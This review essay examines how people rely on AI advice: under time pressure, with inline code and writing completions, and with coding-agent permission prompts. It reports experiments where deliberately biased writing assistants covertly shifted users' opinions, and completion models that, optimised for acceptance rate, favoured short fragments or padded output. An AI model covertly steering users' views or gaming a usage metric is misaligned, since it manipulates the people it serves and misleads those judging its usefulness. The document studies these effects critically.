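In *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure*, Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues (2024) asked people to prescribe medicines to imaginary aliens. Each alien had a list of symptoms and its own set of rules linking symptoms to medicines. Under some rules, a combination of symptoms implied another symptom, which then pointed to a medicine. Two medicines worked for each alien. The one that treated more of the symptoms earned a full point, and the other earned half a point.

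The AI recommended the best medicine 60% of the time, the second-best 20% and a wrong one 20%, for an average score of 70%. It also named the implied symptom behind its choice. One group saw this advice together with the puzzle. Another group had to answer first, then saw the advice and could change their answer. A third group had no AI, and a fourth got a random mix of all three arrangements.

Some participants also had two timers on their screens. One counted down from 60 seconds on each puzzle, turned red at zero and then ran into negative numbers, but people could keep working. People who answered first got another 20 seconds to reconsider. The other timer counted down the session, which lasted 20 minutes whether or not people could see the timers. The timers therefore changed how visible the time was without changing how much of it people had, so the "time pressure" was partly a matter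 of interface design.

The table shows results for 316 people, each of whom worked either entirely with timers or entirely without them. Overreliance here means giving the AI's answer when it was second-best or wrong.

| | Score, no timers | Score, timers | Seconds per puzzle, no timers | Seconds per puzzle, timers | Overreliance, no timers | Overreliance, timers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 66% | 51% | 86 | 44 | – | – |
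| Advice first | 77% | 74% | 76 | 41 | 41% | 59% |
| Own answer first | 79% | 76% | 79 | 55 | 36% | 44% |
| Mixed | 73% | 73% | 76 | 54 | 50% | 44% |

Among people who saw the advice first, the timers raised overreliance by 18 percentage points (p = 0.008), but scores fell by only three points. One reason is that the AI's advice was less than ideal on 40% of the puzzles, so the extra overreliance affected only about 7% of all answers. Another is that half of the flawed recommendations were still worth half a point. Timed participants may also have followed good advice more often, which the overreliance figure doesn't measure.

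The timers lowered scores more for people without AI, whose scores fell by 15 points. Someone who copied every recommendation would have scored 70%, more than people scored alone even without timers. At 41 seconds per puzzle, a person finishes about 29 puzzles in 20 minutes and earns about 22 points. Timed participants who answered before seeing the advice would finish about 22 puzzles and earn 17 points. By this measure, the group that overrelied most also did best, because the instructions asked people to treat as many aliens as they could and a wrong prescription harmed nobody. In an emergency room, Swaroop and colleagues' example of a time-pressured setting, the harm from one wrong prescription could outweigh the benefit of several quick ones.

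The times also suggest that most people didn't simply copy the advice. Timed participants who saw it first were only three seconds faster per puzzle than timed participants who had no advice. They may have started checking and stopped early, but the same average could also come from a mix of people who copied at once and people who worked through every rule.

It is less clear how much answering first reduced the timers' effect. With timers, overreliance was lower among people who answered first than among people who saw the advice first (44% against 59%, p = 0.04). But the timers raised overreliance in both groups, by eight points among those who answered first and 18 points among those who saw the advice first. The difference between those rises could be chance, because the published standard errors give it a margin of about 17 points either way.

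In an earlier experiment in the same paper, 159 people alternated between five-minute blocks with and without timers. Overreliance on advice shown first was 51% without timers and 56% with them, not a significant difference (p = 0.13). After a timed block, people kept working at the faster pace even without timers. This may have hidden the timers' effect, since untimed overreliance was ten points higher than in the experiment where untimed participants never saw a timer. It also suggests that habits formed under a deadline can outlast it, at least for a few minutes.

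### More time to reconsider

In *How Time Pressure in Different Phases of Decision-Making Influences Human-AI Collaboration*, Cao, Gomez and Huang (2023) limited the time for two stages of a decision separately. Participants in spatial reasoning and counting tasks answered on their own, saw an AI's suggestion and then gave a final answer. They were more likely to follow the AI when they had longer for the final answer. The effect of the time allowed for the first answer depended on the task, and people generally stuck with their first answer.

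More time increased acceptance here, probably because hurried people give whichever answer takes the least work. If they have already answered, keeping that answer is quicker than reading the AI's suggestion, comparing the two and deciding to switch. But when the AI's suggestion is the only answer in front of them, accepting it is the quickest way to finish.

A time limit can raise or lower acceptance of AI advice, depending on what people do when they run out of time. Suppose that 40% of people give the AI's answer when they have time to think it through, and that a time limit keeps half of all people from finishing. If those who run out of time keep an answer they have already given, the share who follow the AI falls to 20%. If they take the AI's suggestion instead, the share rises to 70%.

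People with more time may follow the AI more often because they notice that it is right, which is not overreliance. *Designing AI-Based Work Processes*, a study of medical diagnosis, found that participants who saw AI advice after making their own diagnosis were better at telling correct from incorrect advice than those who saw it beforehand. They also benefited more from good advice that contradicted them. If people run out of time to compare the advice with their own judgment, they will probably reject some good advice along with the bad.

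In the alien puzzles, timers slightly raised overreliance even among people who had already answered, which seems to conflict with this account. But those timers hurried both the first answer and the decision about whether to change it. A rushed first answer is easier to abandon, which could offset the lack of time to reconsider it.

### Pathologists with ten seconds per image

In *Automation Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Decision-Making under Time Pressure in Computational Pathology* (Rosbach, Ganz and colleagues, 2024), 28 pathologists, pathology residents and other pathology staff estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images of tissue. They did this alone and then, two weeks later, with an AI's estimate on the screen. In each round, half of the images came with a ten-second countdown. The AI's estimates came from a working detection model rather than a script, and the model was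 highly accurate on only about half of the images.

One method of DNA sequencing requires a sample with at least 25% tumour cells, so the researchers counted an estimate as correct if it fell on the right side of 25%. Of the 560 estimates made with the AI, 38 (about 7%) were wrong where the same expert had been right alone, and 29 were right where the expert had been wrong alone.

The 7% is a share of all the AI-assisted estimates, including the many in which the AI was right or the expert was initially wrong. It therefore understates how often experts followed wrong advice when their own estimate had been right. If experts had been right and the AI wrong in 140 of the 560 cases, for example, they would have followed the wrong advice in 27% of those cases.

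The 7% may also be too high. No group estimated the same images twice without the AI, so nobody knows how many answers would have crossed the 25% line anyway. Pathologists often disagree about these percentages, and one pathologist's estimates probably vary over two weeks too.

Bad advice overturned a correct estimate in 19 of 280 cases with the countdown and 19 of 280 without it. With so few cases, time pressure could still have raised or lowered the true rate by about four percentage points.

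The errors in these cases were larger under the countdown, averaging 27.8 percentage points compared with 19.4 without it. Rosbach and colleagues interpret this as more severe automation bias. But each average comes from only 19 estimates, and the reported standard deviations are large enough that the gap could easily be due to chance.

The best evidence that the countdown increased reliance comes from how far the experts moved towards the AI. The researchers calculated the weight each person gave the advice as

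weight = |final − first| / (|final − first| + |final − AI|)

An expert who first said 40%, saw the AI's 60% and settled on 50% would have a weight of 0.5. The average weight rose from 0.49 without the countdown to 0.55 with it (p < 0.01).

Giving the AI more weight may have been sensible. Working alone, the experts were off by an average of 13.6 points without the countdown and 15.3 with it, so they had reason to trust their hurried estimates less. With the AI, they were off by an average of 11.7 points without the countdown and 12.2 with it. Hurried experts with the AI were slightly more accurate, on average, than unhurried experts working alone.

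The formula can also count inconsistency as reliance. If the same expert had moved from 40% to 30%, away from the AI's 60%, the weight would still be 0.25. A countdown that made people's estimates more erratic could raise the average weight even if nobody gave more attention to the AI.

*When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right*, a companion paper by Rosbach, Kießig and colleagues (2024), used the same set-up to study confirmation bias. Experts in the study tended to adopt wrong advice more when it was close to their own wrong estimate. Time pressure appeared to weaken this tendency even as it increased reliance overall. Hurried experts may have moved towards the AI's figure without checking as closely whether it matched their own estimate.

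*Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) reports almost the same change in weight, from 0.48 to 0.54 (p = 0.017), also among 28 people. Because the figures are so similar, it is probably another analysis of the same experiment and shouldn't count as a replication. The detection model is also dated. Current models may make fewer or different errors, so the 7% is a poor guide to how often pathologists accept bad advice now.

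### A queue instead of a countdown

Rosbach and colleagues acknowledge that pathologists normally face a pile of specimens, not a separate countdown for each one. Snyder, Keppler and Leider (2026), in *Algorithm Reliance*, created the pressure of a backlog with a queue of simulated customers waiting for joke recommendations. Participants saw how each customer had rated four jokes and chose one of eight others to recommend. More than 400 people took part, according to a press release on Newswise.

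Snyder and colleagues told participants in the busiest condition that a new customer would arrive every eight seconds on average. Participants earned more if the customer liked the joke, plus a bonus for serving customers quickly, counting waiting time. One button selected the algorithm's recommendation and another submitted it.

When customers queue, each extra second spent on one also delays everyone waiting behind. A participant who takes 12 seconds per customer can serve 25 in a five-minute round, but about 37 will arrive, and the participant earns nothing for the remaining 12 or so. In the rule for when to check an output, a longer queue raises w, the value of a minute now.

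Participants were more willing to use the algorithm's advice when the queue was busy and when the algorithm was better. But they served customers faster than people without an algorithm only when both were true. Otherwise, people who used the advice could still spend a long time considering it. With both a busy queue and the better algorithm, participants became especially fast in later rounds as they increasingly defaulted to the algorithm's choice.

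This experiment is closer than the others to the situation of a worker with a finished draft and an Accept button. The serving times also give some idea of how long people considered a recommendation, which an acceptance rate can't show.

Defaulting to the better algorithm was often a good choice, since people who had it made better recommendations than people with no algorithm. People with the worse algorithm did slightly worse than people with none. Snyder says in the press release that workers need time to learn that an algorithm performs well before they will take its advice quickly. The faster work in later rounds fits this explanation, although practice at the task may also have made people faster.

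### Combining time limits with money

The joke experiment paid people for both quality and speed, so it gave them a reason to be careful and a reason to hurry. Experiments that vary only the money can help show the effect of having a reason to be careful. In an earlier experiment by Marcoccia and colleagues, people with money at stake asked for less AI advice, which could have explained their improved accuracy. In a further experiment with 853 people, the researchers removed participants' choice over whether to receive advice. Financial stakes improved accuracy only among those who received it. Since these people could not avoid the advice, they must have resisted it more often after seeing it.

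In *Human Reliance on AI Recommendations Under Time Constraints and Varying Financial Incentives*, a trial registered in August 2026, Chupak, Loeb and Makowsky (2026) planned to recruit 400 people to count objects in images, with a fixed time for each task. A correct answer earns $0.25, and a wrong one loses $0.125, $0.25 or $0.375, depending on the group. The AI is right two-thirds of the time. Someone who always copied it would gain an average of 12.5 cents per task at the lowest penalty and about four cents at the highest, so copying is profitable in every group.

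Because everyone has the same time limit, the trial can show how penalties affect people under time pressure, but not the effect of the time pressure itself. Unlike in most of the other experiments, the researchers record when someone reveals the AI's answer separately from when they press a button to fill it in, so people who ignored the advice can be distinguished from people who saw it and rejected it. The registry still listed the trial as ongoing in September 2026.

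### Why the results differ

The experiments measured following in different ways, so the table compares only the direction of the change under time pressure.

| Task | Source of time pressure | What people had to do to follow the AI | Following under pressure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning puzzles | 30-second limit | Open a chatbot, ask and type in its answer | Fell slightly |
| Alien medicines, advice first | Visible timers | Choose the medicine it named | Rose |
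| Alien medicines, own answer first | Visible timers | Change an answer already given | Rose slightly |
| Spatial reasoning and counting | Less time for the final answer | Change an answer already given | Fell |
| Tumour cells | 10-second limit | Enter an estimate near the AI's | Rose slightly |
| Joke recommendations | Busy queue | Press one button and submit | Rose |

Time pressure mostly made people follow the AI more when its answer was already on the screen or one click away, and less when using it took extra steps. This fits the idea that people under pressure choose whatever takes the least work. It also nearly fits a simpler explanation, that time pressure makes people follow advice more whenever it comes before their own answer. The two explanations are hard to separate because advice that comes first is usually also the easiest answer to give.

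In the reasoning puzzles, people could consult the chatbot before submitting any answer. If order were all that mattered, the countdown should have made them follow the chatbot more, but they followed it slightly less. This favours the explanation based on effort only slightly, because timeouts may have distorted the follow rates.

People also sometimes misjudge whether an AI tool is worth the time it takes. *To Use or Not to Use*, an experiment with 508 people, varied how long an AI tool took to respond. Participants gave up on it too early in some conditions and waited for it too long in others. Even if effort is the right explanation, it won't predict exactly when a slow tool stops being worth using.

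Expertise might explain why the pathologists moved only slightly towards the AI. They switched to its side of the 25% line in 67 of 560 estimates, and Rosbach and colleagues describe them as largely unwilling to adopt advice that contradicted their first judgment. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, people who were more confident in their unaided estimates gave the AI slightly less weight, although that result was borderline (p = 0.050). But more confident people aren't necessarily more skilled, and neither the pathology study nor the alien study compared experts with novices on the same task.

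Some of the variation between people has little to do with expertise. Everyone was new to the alien puzzles, yet those who overrelied most in the first half of the session tended to do so again in the second. In an exploratory analysis of hard puzzles under time pressure, Swaroop and colleagues found that these people scored 55% when they saw the advice first and 70% when they had to answer before seeing it. The others did about equally well either way.

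The tightness of the time limit doesn't explain the pattern on its own. One rough measure of tightness is how much the limit worsened the performance of people working without AI. It reduced their scores by about 30% on the reasoning puzzles and 23% on the alien puzzles, and it increased the pathologists' average error by 13%. By this measure, the limit was tightest on the reasoning puzzles, yet people there followed the AI's advice slightly less with the limit than without it.

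Tightening a time limit could still make people follow AI advice more at first and then less. A moderate limit may leave people time to read the advice but not to check it, while a very short one may not leave them time to read it at all. Testing this would require several limits on the same task, with the AI's answer already on the screen. *Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints* (2026) varies both the time available and when people get access to a chatbot, but questioning the chatbot also takes time.

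Whether the same people worked with and without a timer may also explain some of the disagreement. In the alien experiments, the effect was clear when different people worked under each condition, and unclear when the same people worked under both. The pathologists also worked under both conditions, one after the other. If they carried hurried habits into the images without a countdown, the rise from 0.49 to 0.55 may be smaller than the difference between a department that always works against the clock and one that never does.

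## Inline completions in code and prose

An inline completion is text that an AI tool proposes at the cursor while someone is writing. Accepting it takes one keypress, and the writer's hands are already on the keyboard. The studies of inline completions did not vary how much time people had, so they provide evidence about interface design but almost none about deadlines.

### From a pause to a keystroke

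Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues (2022), in *Reading Between the Lines*, describe how the code-completion tool GitHub Copilot worked in August 2022. When the programmer paused, Copilot sent part of the code to a language model, which returned a likely continuation that appeared in grey after the cursor. Pressing Tab added it to the code, while pressing Escape or typing something different removed it. Copilot logged when each suggestion appeared and when the programmer accepted or rejected it.

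Prose completions work much the same way. In *Framing an AI with Values Reduces AI Reliance in AI-supported Writing Tasks* (2026), participants saw suggestions of up to ten words in light grey and pressed Tab to accept them.

A coding agent's permission prompt holds up the action until someone answers, but a programmer can dismiss an inline completion by continuing to type. Programmers who already know what to write therefore reject suggestions by default, and programmers do reject most suggestions. But when they have paused because they don't know what comes next, continuing to type is hard, and pressing Tab is the easiest way forward.

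### What programmers were doing when they pressed Tab

Mozannar and colleagues gave 21 programmers, 11 of whom had never used Copilot before, a coding task of up to 20 minutes with Copilot switched on. Keystroke logs don't show what people were thinking, so immediately afterwards the programmers watched a recording of their own session and labelled each interval between logged events with one of 12 activities, such as writing new code or checking a suggestion. The researchers call this set of labels CUPS, short for CodeRec User Programming States.

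The programmers accepted 34% of the 1,024 suggestions they saw, with individual rates from 14% to 61%. They spent 22% of the average session checking suggestions, more than on any other activity, and 14% writing new code.

Acceptance depended on what programmers were doing when a suggestion appeared. They accepted 80% of the suggestions they were checking, but only 12% of those that appeared while they were thinking about other code to write and 7% of those that appeared while they were writing new code. They probably rejected many suggestions without judging them because they were busy with something else. The overall acceptance rate of 34% therefore depends partly on how often Copilot made suggestions at a bad moment.

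The programmers used the label "deferring thought", the study's name for deferred verification, 61 times. If each use refers to one suggestion, they deferred verifying about one in six of the suggestions they accepted.

### Reading the code later, or not at all

Copilot's design gave programmers two reasons to defer checking. Code editors normally colour code to make it easier to read, but a suggestion stayed grey until the programmer accepted it. Copilot also often proposed one line at a time. In one of the paper's examples, Copilot suggests a line that uses a function called "cost" before suggesting the function. A programmer can't tell whether the line is right until the function exists. The length of the suggestions doesn't seem to have mattered. Deferred suggestions averaged 76 characters and those checked first averaged 69, but the difference was not statistically significant.

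Accepting a suggestion can therefore be a way to read it properly. For deferred suggestions, the median checking time was 1.99 seconds before acceptance, but 6.48 seconds when the researchers included checks made afterwards. The mean rose from 3.3 to 15.2 seconds. Programmers also went back to 19% of the accepted suggestions they had already checked.

How long someone takes to accept a suggestion is a poor indicator of whether they checked it first. People took an average of 3.3 seconds to accept a suggestion when they deferred checking it and 4.0 seconds when they checked it first.

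Deferring a check can also create what Mozannar and colleagues call a verification debt, since the programmer may or may not check the suggestion later. Programmers checked 53.2% of deferred suggestions immediately after accepting them. This is a minimum for how often they came back, because in the other cases they may have accepted several more lines and checked them together, found problems when they ran the code, or never looked again.

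Whether deferring is a good idea depends on how much easier the later check is and how likely it is to happen. Suppose a programmer catches 50% of errors when checking grey lines immediately, and 80% when checking them later, in colour and with the surrounding code in place. Deferring then catches more errors only if the programmer returns to more than 62.5% of the deferred lines (0.5 ÷ 0.8). The study reports only the immediate checks, so it doesn't show whether programmers met such a threshold.

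Programmers later edited 53% of the deferred suggestions they accepted, compared with 18% of those they had checked first. This difference alone doesn't show that deferring leads people to accept worse code, because people who check first can reject bad suggestions instead of accepting and editing them. Of every 100 suggestions they checked, programmers rejected 20 and edited about 14. If all 20 rejected suggestions would also have needed editing, the comparable figure for checked suggestions would be 34%. Elsewhere, the paper gives the acceptance rate for checked suggestions as 70%, which would raise the figure to about 43%.

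Rejection could therefore explain much of the gap between 18% and 53%. Chance may explain some of the rest, since a figure of 53% from about 60 suggestions has a margin of error of roughly 13 percentage points. Programmers may also have deferred checking mainly when a suggestion was visibly unfinished and would need editing anyway.

The edits are also evidence that programmers returned to much of the code, since they had to notice something to change it. The 47% they left alone could have been correct or unread. Mozannar and colleagues did not count the errors left in the finished programs, so the study can't show how much harm came from putting off judgment. The habit may have changed since 2022. Copilot can now complete blocks of several lines, which removes one of the reasons to accept a line before judging it.

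### Acceptance rate as a measure of success

Companies that make completion tools can easily record when users accept a suggestion, and they have used acceptance to judge how useful their tools are. In *Productivity Assessment of Neural Code Completion*, Ziegler, Kalliamvakou and colleagues at GitHub (2022) tested whether acceptance was a good measure of usefulness. They emailed a survey to 17,420 Copilot users and matched 2,047 responses to usage data. The survey asked people how far they agreed with statements such as "I complete tasks faster when using GitHub Copilot."

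Acceptance rate predicted how productive people felt better than any other measure tested, but the correlation was only 0.24, so it accounted for about 6% of the variation in their answers. On average, 46% of a user's accepted code suggestions were still unchanged after ten minutes, and 76% were at least mostly unchanged. The share that stayed unchanged did not correlate with how productive people felt.

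Ziegler and colleagues explain this by noting that a suggestion can be a useful template even if the programmer rewrites it. This is plausible, but people can also misjudge their own productivity. A 2025 evaluation cited by JetBrains researchers found that experienced developers felt about 20% more productive with AI when they were about 20% less productive. Acceptance rate could therefore be a good predictor of how productive developers feel but a poor measure of how productive they are.

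In Ziegler and colleagues' usage data, the acceptance rate for suggestions in the United States was 21.2% during working hours and 23.5% at weekends. The time of day or week made very little difference once the researchers accounted for when each person usually worked. People accepted a smaller share of suggestions when they worked outside their usual hours, whatever those were. The gap between working hours and weekends therefore doesn't show that people are more careful at work, or that pressure at work makes them accept less, and the study did not record deadlines.

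A measure that works for monitoring a tool can fail once designers try to maximise it. Ziegler and colleagues give the example of splitting suggestions in half. Suppose a tool shows 100 suggestions and the user accepts 30. If the tool instead shows the first half of each, and the second half only after the user accepts the first, the same user might accept 60 of 130. The acceptance rate rises from 30% to 46%, but the user presses Tab twice as often to get the same code.

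### Hiding suggestions that people would reject

A tool can also raise its acceptance rate by showing fewer suggestions. Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *When to Show a Suggestion?*, start from the idea that a suggestion is worth showing only if it saves the programmer time. In a slightly simplified form, their rule is to show it if

a > (v + l) / (h − e)

Here a is the probability that the programmer accepts the suggestion, v is the time needed to check it, and l is the time spent waiting for it, which counts only if the programmer is actually waiting. Writing the code by hand takes h, and editing an accepted suggestion takes e. The numerator is the time spent on every suggestion, and the denominator is the time saved when the programmer accepts one.

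If a suggestion takes five seconds to check and ten to edit, and the code would take 30 seconds to write, the suggestion is worth showing when the chance of acceptance is above 25% (5 ÷ 20). If the code would take only ten seconds to write and the suggestion needs no editing, the threshold rises to 50% (5 ÷ 10). Short, obvious completions therefore need a higher chance of acceptance than long ones.

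The rule includes the time a programmer spends checking and editing a suggestion, but not the loss from an error they miss. If someone accepts a suggestion after a one-second glance and never edits it, v is very small and e is zero. By this rule, showing the suggestion was an excellent decision, even if it contained a bug that later took an hour to find. The formula for checking in the first section included that hour as L.

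In practice, the researchers couldn't predict the times well. Their best model of checking time explained only 13% of the variation, so their system relies on predicting whether the programmer will accept a suggestion. It first makes a prediction from the code and the programmer's recent behaviour, and if rejection seems very likely, it doesn't generate a suggestion. Otherwise, it generates one and uses a second prediction to determine whether to show it.

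Mozannar and colleagues tested the system on two weeks of past data from 535 programmers, covering 168,807 suggestions. It could have hidden 25% of the suggestions Copilot had shown, and programmers had rejected about 95% of those. A more aggressive version would have hidden 53%, of which programmers had rejected 91%.

The more aggressive version shows how misleading a rising acceptance rate can be. Out of every 100 suggestions, programmers originally accepted 22.5. The system would hide 52.9 of the 100, including about 4.6 that people had accepted. They would then accept 17.9 of the remaining 47.1, or 38%. (The paper gives 45.6%, which its authors expect to be too high. Its formula deducts only about one of the 4.6 lost acceptances.) The acceptance rate would rise by more than 15 percentage points, even though programmers would lose a fifth of the suggestions they had accepted and the remaining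 ones would be no better than before.

Live trials at JetBrains, a company that makes code editors, had similar results. In *Control Models for In-IDE Code Completion*, de Moor, Hrynevich and colleagues (2026) tested a filter that hides generated suggestions and a trigger that decides whether to generate one. The filter trial compared users with and without the filter. In the trigger trial, everyone had the filter. The table shows relative changes, so a rise from 30% to 33% would appear as +10%.

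| | Filter, Java | Filter, Python | Filter, Kotlin | Trigger, Kotlin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Users in the trial | 278 | 205 | 157 | 3,511 |
| Acceptance rate | +46.5% | +32.9% | +47.6% | +2.7% |
| Share of code written by the tool | −9.6% | −14.0% | −13.9% | −2.4% |

Acceptance rates rose in all four trials, while the share of code that came from completions fell. The falls in the three filter trials were not statistically significant, but the smaller fall in the much larger trigger trial was. The filter also removed code that wouldn't compile, so some of the rise in acceptance may reflect better suggestions.

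Hiding poor suggestions can still be worthwhile because it interrupts people less often. They may also read the remaining suggestions more carefully, but de Moor and colleagues did not measure how carefully people read.

### Choosing suggestions that people will accept

Choosing a suggestion's content by how likely programmers are to accept it carries a further risk. Mozannar and colleagues (2023) tested this on 164 programming problems with known solutions. For each problem, they cut the correct solution off at every possible point and used a model trained on past acceptances to predict which version a programmer would be most likely to accept. Ideally, the model would have ranked the complete solution highest.

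When the prompt contained only a description of the problem, the model did not clearly rank any length above the others. When the prompt also included at least one line of code, the top-ranked length for more than 60 of the problems fell within the first fifth of the solution. For at least 40, it was a single token, which may be only a word or a symbol.

People are more likely to accept a short fragment because it contains less that could be wrong. A tool that maximised acceptance could therefore offer less useful suggestions, even if its model could write the whole solution. Mozannar and colleagues tested this on stored problems, not in a trial with programmers, and they note that the preference for short suggestions could partly come from Copilot having shown many of them in the past.

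According to GitHub's *The road to better completions*, the company optimised the original Copilot for the highest possible acceptance rate, then realised that this could favour large numbers of simple, short suggestions. It now also tracks how many of the accepted characters stay in the code. With a newer model, this measure rose by 20% and the acceptance rate by 12%.

Counting characters reduces the incentive to split suggestions into pieces, and counting only retained characters excludes code that the programmer soon deletes. Neither change shows whether anyone checked the code, because a wrong line that a programmer accepts and never looks at again still counts in full. When GitHub used rewards and penalties to train a model for usefulness, an early version produced completions that were too long and padded with comments, so the company added a penalty for unnecessary comments.

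### How predictable acceptance is

*Pre-Filtering Code Suggestions using Developer Behavioral Telemetry to Optimize LLM-Assisted Programming* (2025) describes a filter in live use that decides whether to show suggestions based only on the developer's behaviour, without using the content of the prompt or the model's confidence. This suggests that acceptance can be predicted without examining the suggestion, and so may not mainly reflect the suggestion's quality.

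In *Predicting Developer Acceptance of AI-Generated Code Suggestions*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) studied about 66,000 suggestions shown to 113 developers at a large technology company over six months. Their model correctly predicted whether a suggestion was accepted 92.2% of the time on a test set with equal numbers of accepted and rejected suggestions. The two most useful predictors were the version of the code editor and the developer's recent acceptance rate. The length of a suggestion and its similarity to the preceding code didn't reliably separate accepted from rejected suggestions.

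This doesn't mean developers ignored quality. Jiang and colleagues think the most important factor is whether the suggestion matches what the developer intends to write, a factor that logs don't record. Developers also accepted fewer suggestions in newer versions of the editor. The company attributes the drop to the AI model, which had been trained on older code and had become less relevant as programming libraries changed. If so, developers noticed the suggestions were getting worse.

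A developer's past acceptance rate could be a good predictor of whether they will accept the next suggestion, because they may accept suggestions by habit or work on tasks that the tool handles well. A filter that relies on past acceptance can't tell these cases apart, so it will tend to show more suggestions to anyone who accepts most of them, including those who accept without reading.

### What people write when the next phrase is on the screen

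Programmers can run their code to see whether a suggestion works, but writers have no similar test for an opinion or a turn of phrase. Studies of prose have therefore looked at how suggestions change what people write. According to *Reactive Writers*, Arnold, Chauncey and Gajos found in 2020 that predictive text led people to write in more predictable language. The same researchers had earlier found that suggestions with a positive slant made people's writing more positive.

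More recent experiments have used assistants that argue for a particular view. *Writing with AI help can shift your opinions* (Waldron, 2023) describes one in which Maurice Jakesch and colleagues asked more than 1,500 people to write about whether social media is good for society. Some used an assistant secretly biased for or against social media. They were twice as likely to write a paragraph agreeing with the assistant as people who wrote without AI, and more likely to say afterwards that they shared its opinion.

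*Reactive Writers* analysed the logs of 1,291 of these writing sessions. The assistant made a suggestion after a pause of about two seconds, often while the person was still thinking. On average, people with an assistant took about 31% of their text from it but finished only about 7.5% sooner, in roughly 249 seconds instead of 269. If time had fallen in proportion to the text they had to write, they would have saved about 83 seconds. Much of the difference went on reading suggestions, and the researchers estimate that people spent at least 37 to 42 seconds evaluating them.

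The researchers also interviewed 19 other people who had just used a similar assistant. Most accepted a suggestion if they broadly agreed with it. One had planned to write mainly about the benefits of social media but accepted a series of critical suggestions because they "weren't wrong". This person had judged each suggestion, perhaps correctly, before accepting it. The essay still changed direction, because checking whether each point is true doesn't reveal which points the assistant has left out.

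Some people became less careful as they went on. Two said they read the first few suggestions in full but, once they trusted the assistant, pressed Tab before reading the whole sentence. Others felt free to accept suggestions because they could change them later. When they edited, they often changed the wording but kept the idea. This resembles programmers' deferred verification, except that the later check was mostly for style.

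The logs show the same influence on a larger scale. "Addiction and distraction" was the topic of 18.6% of the critical assistant's suggestions and 14.5% of the text in essays written with it. People who saw at least one suggestion on a topic had about four times the odds of writing about it, and 1.65 times the odds when the researchers counted only words people had typed themselves. These ratios probably overstate the assistant's effect, because it continued whatever people were already writing and so made more suggestions on topics they had chosen. The difference between the groups with positive and critical assistants is stronger evidence because Jakesch and colleagues assigned the assistants experimentally.

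### Influence without acceptance

Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues (2025) ran follow-up experiments with 2,582 people, reported in *Biased AI writing assistants shift users' attitudes on societal issues*. The topics included standardized testing, the death penalty and voting rights for felons, according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*. Participants' attitudes moved towards the assistant's position, and they moved further than when people saw similar material as static text, so reading the arguments doesn't explain the whole effect. Seeing them while writing seems to add something, perhaps because people work the suggested ideas into their own argument.

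PsyPost's *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* reports that participants' views shifted by nearly half a point on a five-point scale. The shift also appeared among the roughly 30% of participants who accepted none of the suggested words, so a log of acceptances would show no influence on them. Some interviewees in *Reactive Writers* described how this can happen. They rejected a suggestion but then wrote about the same topic, sometimes to argue against it.

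Mor Naaman, one of the researchers, told Scientific American that they had warned people about the bias either before or after the task and that "nothing helped". Most participants did not notice the bias or the change in their own views. By contrast, *Framing an AI with Values Reduces AI Reliance in AI-supported Writing Tasks* reports that people relied on the AI less when it was described as having values. The two results are compatible, because people can use fewer of an assistant's words and still be influenced by its ideas.

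The experiments on attitudes used deliberately biased assistants, so the size of the shift is not a good estimate of an ordinary email tool's effect. The tendency to accept text that seems good enough may be more general. In *How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions* (2026), 1,501 people in the UK wrote paragraphs about their opinions on political issues. An AI then produced its own version of each paragraph, and the researchers asked people to edit it until it reflected their opinion. They edited only 23% of the paragraphs, and most of the changes were minor.

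These were whole paragraphs, not inline completions, and the writers had already worked out their own arguments. Leaving a paragraph unedited would be reasonable if it expressed those arguments well. But in some cases the AI had only a number from 0 to 100 showing how strongly the person agreed with a proposition, so it had to make up the reasons. People still edited fewer than 30% of those paragraphs. They may have found the AI's reasons as convincing as their own, or checked only that the paragraph took their side.

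## Permission prompts in coding agents

Approving a bad command from a coding agent can be harder to undo than accepting a bad inline completion. The completion stays in the file, where someone may still find the mistake, but a command can delete the whole file as soon as the user approves it.

### What the user sees

The documentation for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, includes a typical prompt. The agent wants to run a project's tests. The prompt gives a short description ("Run the test suite"), the command itself (npm test) and a question asking whether to proceed. The user can choose from four answers:

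- yes, this once
- yes, and don't ask again about this command
- yes, and switch to auto mode, in which an automated check reviews the agent's actions in place of the user
- no

Three of the four answers approve the command, and two of those also reduce the number of later prompts. "Don't ask again" applies to all future sessions in the same project for a command, but only until the end of the session for a file change. Refusing takes more effort, because if the user answers no without giving a reason, the agent usually stops and the user has to tell it what to do next.

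Users can also turn almost all prompts off, which Anthropic advises only in isolated environments where the agent can't cause damage. According to Anthropic, 25% of interactive sessions start this way. By June 2026, about half of active users of the terminal version had also written rules that let some commands run without a prompt. Many of these rules were very broad. For example, a rule that allows any command starting with "python" lets the agent run almost anything.

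Users sometimes grant an agent permanent permission without thinking it through. *Options, Not Clicks* (2026) asked 16 users of AI agents how they handled prompts. Thirteen said they used "Always Allow" just to make prompts go away, and only three said they read prompts carefully. The sample was small, and the researchers recruited it through university mailing lists and LinkedIn.

### Why people reject more plans than commands

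Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of the agent's plans, which describe the changes it intends to make before it edits anything. The 97% excludes commands that users have allowed in advance and sessions with prompts turned off, so people consider a smaller share of the agent's actions than the figure might suggest.

One reason for the difference may be that a plan gives people more to judge. Wang, Li and Tian (2026), in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem*, compared how agents present their requests. Plans and previews of file changes gave the most information, and a raw single-line command gave the least. Most approval prompts in commercial products use the single-line format.

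A plan also shows what developers most often object to. For *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. When asked why they stepped in while an agent was working, 65% said it had misunderstood the task or was heading in the wrong direction, and 54% said it had chosen a wrong or overcomplicated approach. Only 34% mentioned a risky or destructive command. A reader can spot a misunderstanding in a plan but rarely in a single command.

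Rejecting a plan is also an ordinary part of the work. Claude Code labels the option "No, keep planning", and the user then says what to change, so a programmer who likes a plan but wants one more test will count among the 39%. But refusing a command usually means the user thinks the agent shouldn't run it at all.

People may well read plans more carefully, as Anthropic suggests, but the two rates can't show this, because plans may just need changing more often. A better test would be to put deliberate errors in plans and measure how often people catch them.

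Reviewing the plan can't fully replace reviewing the commands. A user can approve a plan and switch to auto mode in a single answer, which removes most later prompts. But a plan to "clean up the build folder" doesn't show which files the agent will delete, and the agent may run into problems that the plan doesn't cover.

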